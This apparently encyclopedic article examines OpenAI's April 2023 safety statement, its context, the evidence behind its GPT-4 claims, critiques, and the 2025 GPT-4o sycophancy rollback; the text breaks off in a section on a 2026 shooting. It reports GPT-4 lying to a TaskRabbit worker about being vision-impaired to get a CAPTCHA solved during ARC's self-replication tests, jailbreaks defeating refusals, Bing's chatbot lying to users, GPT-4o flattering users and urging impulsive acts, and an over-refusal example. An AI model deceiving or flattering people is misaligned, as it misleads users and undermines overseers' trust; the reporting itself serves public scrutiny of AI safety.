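# OpenAI's April 2023 statement "Our approach to AI safety"

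## What led to the post and what it contained

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* is a short statement about how the company tried to keep its artificial intelligence (AI) products from doing harm. It appeared on OpenAI's website on 5 April 2023 and covered testing, learning from public use, children, privacy and factual accuracy. In the preceding sixteen days, the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, had leaked some customers' data, and well-known researchers had asked AI laboratories to stop training stronger systems for six months. ChatGPT had also become unavailable in Italy as a result of an order from the country's privacy regulator.

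### The company, the chatbot and the models

OpenAI is a San Francisco company that began in 2015 as a non-profit research group and added a capped-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), described it as a company that "studies, builds, and deploys" AI. ChatGPT, its best-known product, takes a typed question or instruction and answers in prose. OpenAI told the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard its later dispute with the Italian regulator, that it had put the chatbot online on 30 November 2022 as a research preview to gather feedback from varied users. It said it had not expected the chatbot to become so popular. A paid version, ChatGPT Plus, followed on 1 February 2023.

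In April 2023, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 for free users and GPT-4 for paying users, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. OpenAI had released GPT-4, the newer model, on 14 March.

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It learns these probabilities from a huge body of writing. The method works because human languages are, as Garante Privacy put it, highly redundant, so the words already written narrow down what can follow.

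Nothing in that loop checks whether the finished sentence is true. A model that has processed thousands of newspaper citations can produce text that looks like one, with a title and a year, whether or not the article exists. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in the post, conceding that sometimes "the next most likely words may not be factually accurate".

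A model that has had only this kind of training will continue almost any text, whether helpful or vile. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, among other tools, to change that. People rate the model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the model towards answers that would score well. *What is OpenAI's plan for making AI safer*, an explainer on an effective altruism forum, summarizes this as rewarding the AI when it does what people want. The technique can teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse requests for content that OpenAI's usage rules disallow, such as hateful or violent material. It works less well against hallucination, because a rater who doesn't notice an invented citation may well give the answer a high rating.

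### From the data leak to the video call

On Monday 20 March 2023, ChatGPT began showing some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the cause to ordinary web software, not the language models. ChatGPT's servers kept user data in a fast temporary store and fetched it over a shared pool of connections. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next person's request could receive it. Usually this only produced an error. But at 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI made a change that caused a spike in cancelled requests, and some users received other people's data.

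The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI took the service offline, patched the bug and apologised. It believed that extremely few people's data had actually reached someone else.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, then organised an open letter headed "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The letter is dated 22 March, but *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, dates the signing to 29 March. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left it, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. By 5 April, more than 1,000 people had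 signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amid ‘hallucinations,’ OpenAI details how it’s striving to improve the accuracy* (2023).

The signatories asked every laboratory to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The pause was meant for writing shared safety rules that independent outside experts would audit. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories answered, "That point is now." SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI rejected the idea of a pause.

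The Garante acted on 30 March. It had opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports of the leak, and its president now issued an emergency order. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, set out its four grounds, all under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law:

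- OpenAI did not inform users, or other people whose data it collected, about what it was doing with that data.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data and using it to train its models.
- What ChatGPT stated did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data.
- It had no means of checking ages, although its own terms reserved the service for people aged 13 or over, and younger children could therefore receive wholly unsuitable answers.

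The leak had prompted the inquiry but was not one of the Garante's objections. The regulator objected to how OpenAI built ChatGPT and ran it day to day, which a software patch could not fix.

The Garante ordered a temporary stop to the processing of personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI then blocked Italian users itself. Newspapers reported this as a ban, and DW's *ChatGPT* (2023) called Italy the first Western country to block the chatbot. The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done to comply. Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), a reprint of the Garante's press release, gives the maximum fine as €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

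Within the same week, the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, received a complaint about dangerous misinformation, according to the press report *Amidst controversies, OpenAI insists safety is mission critical* (2023). On 4 April, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced an investigation prompted by a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed personal information without consent (*OPC launches investigation into ChatGPT*, 2023). The findings did not come until 6 May 2026 (Lifshitz, Hung and Crimi, *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*, 2026). France's regulator was looking into two complaints, and Ireland's was asking the Garante about the basis for its order, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI to offer remedies to resolve Italy's ChatGPT ban* (Chan, 2023).

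President Joe Biden also spoke about AI that week, at the White House on Tuesday 4 April, the day before the post. The date comes from the official transcript, Biden (2023), *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers on Science*; Tech Monitor wrongly put his comments on Wednesday 5 April. He said technology companies had a responsibility to "make sure their products are safe before making them public". When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he replied that it remained to be seen, and that it could be.

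Around the same time, a law professor became the standard example of how a hallucination can harm a person. ChatGPT had accused him of sexually harassing one of his students, citing a 2018 article in *The Washington Post*. SiliconANGLE reported that no such article existed and that the professor had never faced any such accusation. A model working from prediction alone does not search for answers, so the outlet was slightly off in describing hallucination as what happens when a system cannot find an accurate one. The model produces invented and genuine citations by the same word-by-word process, which is why they look alike to the reader. A false accusation against a real person is also inaccurate personal data, which is why a privacy regulator would care about accuracy.

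OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The next day the regulator sent written questions about how ChatGPT worked, what OpenAI told people about their data, how it kept out children under 13 and what had happened on 20 March. On the evening of Wednesday 5 April, the date of the post, Altman joined a video call with the Garante's commissioners. Two of OpenAI's lawyers and its head of public policy also took part, according to Decode39's *ChatGPT ban*. The company maintained that it was complying with privacy law, but promised to send a document by the next day setting out measures to address the regulator's concerns. The dispute continued for years, and in 2026 the Tribunale di Roma ruled that the penalty the Garante had imposed in 2024 was unlawful.

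There is no record of why OpenAI published the post on that day. Chan called it "an apparent response" to the privacy concerns, and *Amidst controversies, OpenAI insists safety is mission critical* treated it as a reply to several controversies. The post did not mention the controversies involving Italy, the pause letter or the leak.

### The text under its six headings

The post is roughly 1,200 words long and has no named author. It is a public statement of policy for general readers, closer to a company brochure than to a technical report. The only measurements in it are two percentages comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. The other numbers are the age limits for users and how long OpenAI had held GPT-4 back. The post includes no timetable for anything the company said it would do.

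OpenAI divided the text into six parts, and each contains at least one claim that an outsider could in principle check:

- *Building increasingly safe AI systems.* OpenAI tests systems before release, consults outside experts and wants regulation to make rigorous safety evaluation general practice. Claim to check: it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training ended.
- *Learning from real-world use to improve safeguards.* Laboratory work cannot predict every use or abuse, so OpenAI releases successive systems and corrects them from experience, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Claim to check: new systems go out gradually, to "a steadily broadening group of people".
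- *Protecting children.* OpenAI forbids several kinds of harmful output and scans uploads to its image tools for known child sexual abuse material. Claim to check: users must be 18, or 13 with a parent's approval, and the company is "looking into verification options".
- *Respecting privacy.* Training data includes personal information from the public internet, which OpenAI tries to remove "where feasible". Claim to check: it does not use data for advertising, for selling its services or for building profiles of people.
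- *Improving factual accuracy.* OpenAI used reports of wrong answers from ChatGPT users to improve the newer model. Claim to check: GPT-4 is 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content.
- *Continued research and engagement.* Safety and capability should advance together, and governments and developers need to govern AI worldwide. Claim to check: OpenAI will be "increasingly cautious" with more capable models, which one can test against how it handled the later ones.

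Three of these parts address issues the Garante had raised a week earlier, but they only partly answer its objections. On privacy, OpenAI said it trained on publicly available text, licensed text, and text written by human reviewers, but it did not name a legal basis for using the personal data in them. On age, it restated the rule that the Garante had complained was not enforced. It also wrote that it would "respond to requests" from people who wanted their information deleted. SiliconANGLE paraphrased this as responding positively to any such request, a much stronger commitment than OpenAI had made.

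The signatories of the pause letter wanted nobody to train anything stronger than GPT-4 for six months. In its post, OpenAI instead described a gap of more than six months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and added that later systems might sometimes need longer. A company can delay releases this way while it keeps training its next model, and OpenAI did not offer to halt training. It also did not offer the audits the signatories had in mind. It wrote of engaging external experts "for feedback", which leaves the decision to release with the company.

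Much of the rest is hard to test. OpenAI called its testing "rigorous", its safeguards "substantial" and its system for monitoring abuse "robust", but didn't say what result would have fallen short of those words. The two percentages are more specific. The second is for disallowed content, which GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce on request. But a relative figure means little without the starting rate, and OpenAI gave neither the starting rates nor a description of the tests in the post itself.

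## The evidence for the claims about GPT-4's testing and accuracy

OpenAI had already published all three of the post's checkable claims about GPT-4 when it released the model three weeks earlier. The fullest account is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes a system card describing the model's risks, tests and safeguards. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI left out the model's size, the computing power used to train it and how it had assembled the training data. Outsiders can therefore compare the post with what OpenAI wrote about its own tests, but they mostly can't rerun the tests.

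### More than six months of safety work

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* dates the end of training to August 2022, about seven months before the release on 14 March 2023, which fits the company's claim. It is much harder to tell how much work OpenAI did in those months. The technical report credits 26 people under "model safety", many of whom also appear under other headings, and doesn't state how long any of them spent on it.

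The work began with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. From August, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, law and education, and gave them early versions of GPT-4. Some specialized in nuclear, chemical and biological risks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). OpenAI used their findings in training. For example, after an early version gave one expert a method for making a dangerous chemical, the company collected more data to teach the model to refuse such requests. OpenAI admitted that its testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the exercise did not cover every risk.

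One tester told the Financial Times (2023) that GPT-4 gave prejudiced opinions when asked about particular groups. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who looked at cyberattacks on military systems, had not expected GPT-4's instructions to be so detailed. But she and other security testers found that the answers became considerably safer as testing went on.

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur on the red team, was more alarmed. The first version he used would help with anything from diagnosing a skin condition to planning a terrorist attack, without objection. OpenAI later showed him a "safety" version, which he found almost the same, and he urged a member of the company's board to try GPT-4. As more of OpenAI's work became public, he concluded that its safety effort had been much larger than the part it let him see, and he now suspects that it was right to release GPT-4 when it did.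 His account supports the claim that the work took place, but it suggests that an outside tester in late 2022 had little way of knowing that.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, examined whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. It then looked at whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. The versions ARC tested were ineffective at these tasks.

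In one of ARC's tasks, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The model, which ARC had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle.

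ARC did not have access to the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. It also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), which might have improved the model's performance. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the released version and fine-tune it before anyone could reliably judge that version. The post's phrase about engaging experts "for feedback" is accurate here, since the most ambitious outside test did not cover the finished product.

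Much of the remaining work went into teaching the model when to refuse. After ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, GPT-4 still made mistakes in both directions. An early version responded to a question about making a bomb with an outline of the steps, but refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI's answer was to use GPT-4 as a grader of its own output:

1. A copy of GPT-4 receives an answer and a set of written rules, usually along with the request.
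2. It sorts the answer into a category, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply.
3. During training, the model earns a reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

OpenAI also had its models rewrite harmful requests into nearly identical harmless ones, to teach GPT-4 to tell the two apart. It paid people to try to get around the refusals and trained the model on the results. This made the refusals harder to get around, but OpenAI conceded that "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat the safeguards, still worked. Automated classifiers and human reviewers looked for rule-breaking, which was meant to catch some of what got through, and OpenAI could warn, suspend or ban repeat offenders. It had designed and tested most of these safeguards in English.

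OpenAI did its own adversarial testing of the launch version of GPT-4 on 10 March, four days before release, although it had tested several similar versions before then. It had also asked professional forecasters what might reduce the risk of a race between AI developers. They predicted that holding GPT-4 back for another six months would help, but OpenAI released it without that delay.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was asked about the pause letter in an Associated Press interview, republished as SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*. "We did not rush out GPT-4," she said, adding that OpenAI had spent six months focusing entirely on the model's safe development and deployment, and that the rollout had been slow.

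### GPT-4 in Bing before the March release

That description is harder to reconcile with the actions of Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and its spokesman Frank Shaw later said that the company had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023. Some members of the public were therefore using the model weeks before 14 March, though Fortune (2023) noted that access was still limited. Counting from August to February gives about six months rather than "more than six months".

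After its launch, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him, and insulted and lied to other users. According to TechYes, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI had warned Microsoft that it might take time to control such answers, but Microsoft released the chatbot anyway.

A reported trial in India is more damaging. Microsoft has said that it and OpenAI set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release, and that they used them for GPT-4. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had quietly tested a new Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, according to the version republished by the NZ Herald. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider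 rollout after learning of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely.

Shaw told the newspaper that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. Microsoft had also told Semafor in 2023 that its chat tests in India, which began in late 2020, ran on "earlier models". Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* describes an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation that found Microsoft had bypassed the joint board and ignored OpenAI's advice against the test. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft then changed its account and confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

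It is unclear when Microsoft reversed its position. A copy of the *New York Times* story on The Lowdown Blog (2024) already says that Shaw "initially denied" the claims, which suggests that the reversal came soon after the story was published, almost two years before the *New Yorker* piece. Either way, the evidence that the trial took place is now fairly strong.

OpenAI's directors seem to have known little about this. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about the company, says that Altman did not tell them about the Indian test. It also says he told them in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

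This doesn't mean that OpenAI made up its months of safety work. But the post's claim that OpenAI "waited over 6 months to deploy GPT-4" is true only of OpenAI's own products. Any trial in 2022 put the model in front of the public within five months of the end of training, while OpenAI was still teaching it which requests to refuse.

### What the 82% figure measured

OpenAI compared how often the two models responded to requests for disallowed content by giving them prompts written to elicit it, in categories such as hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. Classifiers and human reviewers then judged whether each answer contained disallowed content. The post reported the result in its section on protecting children, but OpenAI had sorted the prompts by type of content, not by the age of the person asking.

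OpenAI showed the results in a bar chart with a scale running up to 50% and no values on the bars. Readers can only estimate the rates by eye, and the starting rate makes a large difference:

| GPT-3.5 complies with | After an 82% cut, GPT-4 complies with | Harmful answers per 100,000 such requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests | 5.4% | 5,400 |
| 5% of requests | 0.9% | 900 |

Both rows are hypothetical, and either would justify the sentence in the post. Neither rate would apply to everyday use, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty.

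It is also unclear which version of GPT-3.5 the company meant. The text refers only to "GPT-3.5", but the chart has bars for two versions. The choice of version can affect the size of GPT-4's advantage. In a separate test, human raters preferred GPT-4's answers to those of one GPT-3.5 model on 70.2% of prompts, but to those of another, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on only 61.1%.

OpenAI did publish both rates for another safety test, which used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, to measure how often each model produced toxic text. GPT-3.5 did so 6.48% of the time and GPT-4 0.73%. This 89% fall would have made a stronger claim than the figure in the post, because it is larger and readers can see what it means.

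### What the 40% figure measured

The post's claim about factual accuracy leaves out GPT-3.5's score, but readers can work it out from two other OpenAI documents. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than its latest GPT-3.5 on "internal adversarial factuality evaluations". The GPT-4 technical report describes what is almost certainly the same test in nearly the same words, but gives the gain as 19 percentage points.

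If GPT-3.5 scored *x* per cent, both statements hold when *x* + 19 = 1.4*x*, so *x* is 47.5 and GPT-4 would have scored about 66.5 per cent. These are estimates, because OpenAI probably rounded its figures. Even so, GPT-4 failed roughly a third of the questions, which readers would not gather from "40% more likely to produce factual content".

The questions covered nine subjects, including history, science, code and business. OpenAI counted an answer as accurate if it agreed with an ideal human response. The score alone doesn't show how many of the other third of answers were hallucinations, such as invented sources, because an answer of "I don't know" may also differ from the ideal response.

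The way OpenAI built the test may also have favoured GPT-4. For this kind of error, OpenAI collected real answers flagged as false and created correct versions where it could. It also trained GPT-4 on answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false. If the test questions came from ChatGPT too, they were weighted towards questions that GPT-3.5 had already got wrong, and GPT-4 had trained on similar material. In that case, the gain could be real but larger than people would see on ordinary questions, and GPT-4's accuracy in everyday use could be well above 66.5%.

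On its product page, OpenAI qualified both percentages with the phrase "on our internal evaluations." The post omitted that phrase and did not mention that the factuality test was adversarial, although it did attach a link to the 40% figure. Someone reading only the text would have taken that figure as a general measure of how truthful ChatGPT was, at a time when the chatbot had just falsely accused a law professor of harassment.

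Two other results give some support to the claim that GPT-4 had improved. OpenAI found it was 29 percentage points better at avoiding "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model adds information that is not in a text it was told to rely on. GPT-4 also scored around 60% on TruthfulQA, a public test that pairs questions with tempting wrong answers, which was about twice the score of an earlier version. One question asked for the surname of a guitarist called Elvis who was the son of an actor, and GPT-4 chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins.

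The same training that made GPT-4 more accurate on the factuality tests also made its confidence a worse guide to whether a particular answer was correct. Before the training, the model's confidence closely matched how often it was right. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the two was 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards it was 0.074, about ten times as large.

### The opposite result from NewsGuard

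A week after GPT-4's release, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test that seemed to contradict OpenAI. Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023), in *Misinformation Monitor*, took 100 well-known false stories and asked ChatGPT to write them up as news articles, social media posts or broadcast scripts. GPT-3.5 wrote 80 of the 100 in January, and GPT-4 wrote all 100 in March when given the same prompts. GPT-4 included disclaimers in 23 of its responses, compared with 51 for GPT-3.5.

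One prompt asked for a Soviet-style message claiming that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory. GPT-3.5 refused and explained that the claim was baseless, but GPT-4 wrote the message, beginning with "Comrades!"

Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023) noted that NewsGuard is backed by Microsoft, which had also invested heavily in OpenAI, so NewsGuard's obvious commercial motive would have been to report a better result for GPT-4. But its scoring was strict, and it counted any response containing a false claim as misinformation, even if the chatbot went on to debunk the claim. Some prompts were also close to requests for fiction. One asked for a warning from a woman who had received messages from aliens through a brain implant, and it is debatable whether a chatbot should refuse that.

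The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. OpenAI's factuality test checked whether GPT-4 answered correctly when someone wanted the truth, while NewsGuard checked whether it would write a falsehood when asked, sometimes with instructions to leave out contrary evidence. A model that follows instructions better and has more facts to draw on can improve on the first test and do worse on the second. When asked to claim that the Sandy Hook school shooting was staged, GPT-4 wrote an article that was about twice as long as GPT-3.5's and named real people.

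NewsGuard's findings are a bigger problem for the 82% claim. Arvanitis and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's rules prohibited using its models for disinformation, so many of these requests were arguably for disallowed content. OpenAI did not list disinformation in its examples of the categories it tested. If the test left it out, GPT-4 could have become much better at refusing hateful or criminal requests but worse at refusing to write propaganda, and the post's single percentage would not have shown the decline.

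GPT-4 still produced 98 of 100 false stories when Brewster and Sadeghi (2023) ran a similar test in August. They drew a new random sample, so the drop from 100 to 98 is not evidence of improvement.

Comparing GPT-4's accuracy with that of later models is even harder. A lower error rate in a newer system card can be compared with the 66.5% only if OpenAI used the same questions and marking, and it kept the original test internal. TruthfulQA is better for comparison because its questions are public, provided that the later test uses the same multiple-choice format. But public questions can end up in training data, and OpenAI said it had not checked GPT-4's later training for this.

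## The critical reaction and the argument for learning from public use

OpenAI did not rest its case on its own tests. In the second part of the post, OpenAI gave its reasons for iterative deployment. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. However long researchers test a system, they cannot predict every way people will use or abuse it.
2. People reach OpenAI's best models through its own products or its API, an interface that lets other companies' software call the model. OpenAI can therefore watch for misuse, act on it and build safeguards against what people actually do.
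3. Society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and people have more to contribute to decisions about it once they have used it.
4. Conclusion: OpenAI should release successive systems cautiously, to a growing number of people, and correct them from experience.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it also counts against the conclusion. If researchers can't foresee a harm, members of the public will be the first to run into it. Iterative deployment is safe only if those early harms are small, someone notices them quickly and the company can undo them. OpenAI didn't argue in the post that any of these conditions holds. The third premise is separate from the second, because a company can closely control who uses its models and still release them faster than anyone can adjust.

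### The press and the analysts

Few of the first reactions engaged with the argument. Mashable's *Amidst controversies, OpenAI insists safety is mission critical* called the post a "rebuttal-apology hybrid". It said that, apart from the promise to explore age verification, the post offered mostly "boilerplate platitudes" and little about how OpenAI would reduce risks, enforce its policies or work with regulators.

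Other outlets reported firmer claims than OpenAI had made. Cuthbertson (2023), in *OpenAI confronts AI dangers amid ChatGPT controversy*, wrote that the company claimed its systems were subject to "rigorous safety evaluations". In the sentence he quoted, OpenAI said only that powerful systems should be. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Makers Of ChatGPT, Commit To Developing Safe AI Systems* reported that OpenAI required age verification, but OpenAI was still "looking into" it.

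Two industry analysts quoted by SiliconANGLE were more favorable. Charles King of Pund-IT was glad to see OpenAI being proactive and hoped that Microsoft and Google would follow. He doubted that a pause would help unless China, Russia and North Korea verifiably joined it. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research also welcomed what he called OpenAI's ethical principles, but wondered whether such self-governance would be enough to prevent government regulation.

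A week later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a follow-up. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman on AI Safety, Critics Remain Skeptical* called the original post "more fluff than real" and said Brockman added nothing new. That seems a little harsh, since Brockman wrote that developers should report powerful training runs to governments and that tests for dangerous capabilities should be compulsory, and neither proposal is in the original post. He also gave a better reason for frequent releases. If each model is only slightly better than the last, predictions about the next one have less room to go wrong than they would with rare, large upgrades.

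### The risk that the post left out

The most serious complaint was that the statement did not mention existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future. Search Engine Journal reported that Twitter users were disappointed by the omission, and that one accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission for reckless commercialization.

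Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, made the case more carefully. He thought the plan perfectly reasonable for short-term harms. But OpenAI had presented it as its whole approach to safety, and he saw no sign that its writers thought the technology might one day threaten human survival. He called this a step backwards from earlier OpenAI statements. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay from late February 2023 in which OpenAI said it would act as if the risks were existential, supports him on that point.

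Daniel Eth, an AI researcher, replied that OpenAI was treating two problems separately. *Our approach to alignment research*, an earlier OpenAI post that was still online, dealt with how to control systems more capable than people. The plan was to train models on human feedback, then train them to help people evaluate other models, and eventually have them do alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the field's most pessimistic researchers, disagreed with the plan but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it, according to their colleague Rob Bensinger.

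Eth was probably right about what OpenAI believed, since the company had let the Alignment Research Center test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. But someone reading "Our approach to AI safety" would not have learned that the second problem existed. Mowshowitz said that even a tweet reaffirming both commitments would have cleared up much of the confusion.

OpenAI filled the gap later that year. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a Senate forum on 6 December about a new team working on catastrophic risk, and said that much of what the company understood came from iterative deployment. OpenAI published a safety framework the same month. Anna Tong reported that the company would deploy its latest technology only if it judged the technology safe in specific areas such as cybersecurity and nuclear threats, and that the board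 could reverse executives' decisions.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk under the framework. Protection against them therefore depends more on usage rules and monitoring after release, the part of the system that the post's argument relies on most.

### Whether anyone had time to adjust

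Scott Alexander had already attacked the third premise in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an Astral Codex Ten post replying to the February essay, which had made the same case for gradual release. He wrote that if OpenAI wanted society to adapt, it would release one model, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release the next. Instead, it had launched ChatGPT in late November and helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February, and GPT-4 was on the way. GPT-4 came out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT.

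Alexander then tried to make a better case for OpenAI than the company had made. A careful company might hurry now to gain a lead, then use that lead for safety work once models are dangerous enough for the work to matter most. Rapid progress might also use up the easy improvements early, so later progress would depend on buying more computers, which is slow and easy to see. And an alarming but survivable accident might happen sooner, giving governments more time to respond.

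He doubted all three. Rivals had matched OpenAI's language and image models within months, so the lead kept disappearing. The researchers he knew already had more than enough to study in existing models. The plan also depended on the same companies becoming cautious just when their products became most valuable. Still, he thought critics should welcome the February essay and hold OpenAI to it.

OpenAI restated its argument for learning from public use in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. The company explained that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive in a sudden jump, but now expected a series of increasingly useful systems. In such a world, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The 2023 post relied on this assumption of gradual progress without stating it. One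 model's failures are a fair guide to what the next will do only if abilities increase gradually. OpenAI conceded that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive", and that it might have to keep some future models in secure settings or limit them to trusted users.

OpenAI cited GPT-2, a language model it had at first declined to release in full in 2019 for fear of misuse, as an example of its old thinking. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who had worked on that release, publicly objected that this rewrote history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, sharing what it learned at each stage. Brundage saw this as iterative deployment, unrelated to any expectation of a sudden jump. He also worried that if a company treats past caution as a mistake whenever nothing bad happened, anyone who wants to delay a release will need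 overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Mowshowitz made a similar point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The passage he quoted described the old approach as a level of caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. OpenAI has since changed this to "outsized caution" and added that it "initially" held GPT-2 back. The new wording is more accurate, but it still uses GPT-2 as an example of the approach OpenAI gave up.

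The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, entirely rejected the doctrine of learning from public use. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid that. It also rejects as absurd the idea that studying future risks scientifically requires building ever stronger models. OpenAI's argument does not adequately address these objections when the harm is one that nobody would survive, because there would be no later model to correct. For lesser harms, OpenAI's record since 2023 is a better test than either side's theory.

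### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users by the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began fully withdrawing the update on Monday, which took about 24 hours, so some users had the model for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

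Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and its safety tests mainly covered harm by malicious users. Managers chose to rely on the evaluation and trial results despite the testers' unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

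Learning from users, which the post had recommended, was part of the cause of the flattery. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The small trial then had the same bias because it also measured what people liked. In 2023, OpenAI had used reports of wrong answers to make GPT-4 more accurate. That method works when users can recognize the error, but users who are enjoying flattery are unlikely to report it.

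The case does support the first premise. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and no laboratory test would have revealed that. OpenAI also corrected the problem quickly and was open about it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared the second to a good engineering post-mortem. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

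The episode is harder to reconcile with the post's promise to release systems gradually to "a steadily broadening group of people". OpenAI considered the update minor, didn't announce it in advance, and expanded it from a small trial to all users in about two days. A slower rollout would have given the company the same information while exposing far fewer people to the update's problems.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

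On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's misuse scans had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June, and that the company had banned her without telling the police.

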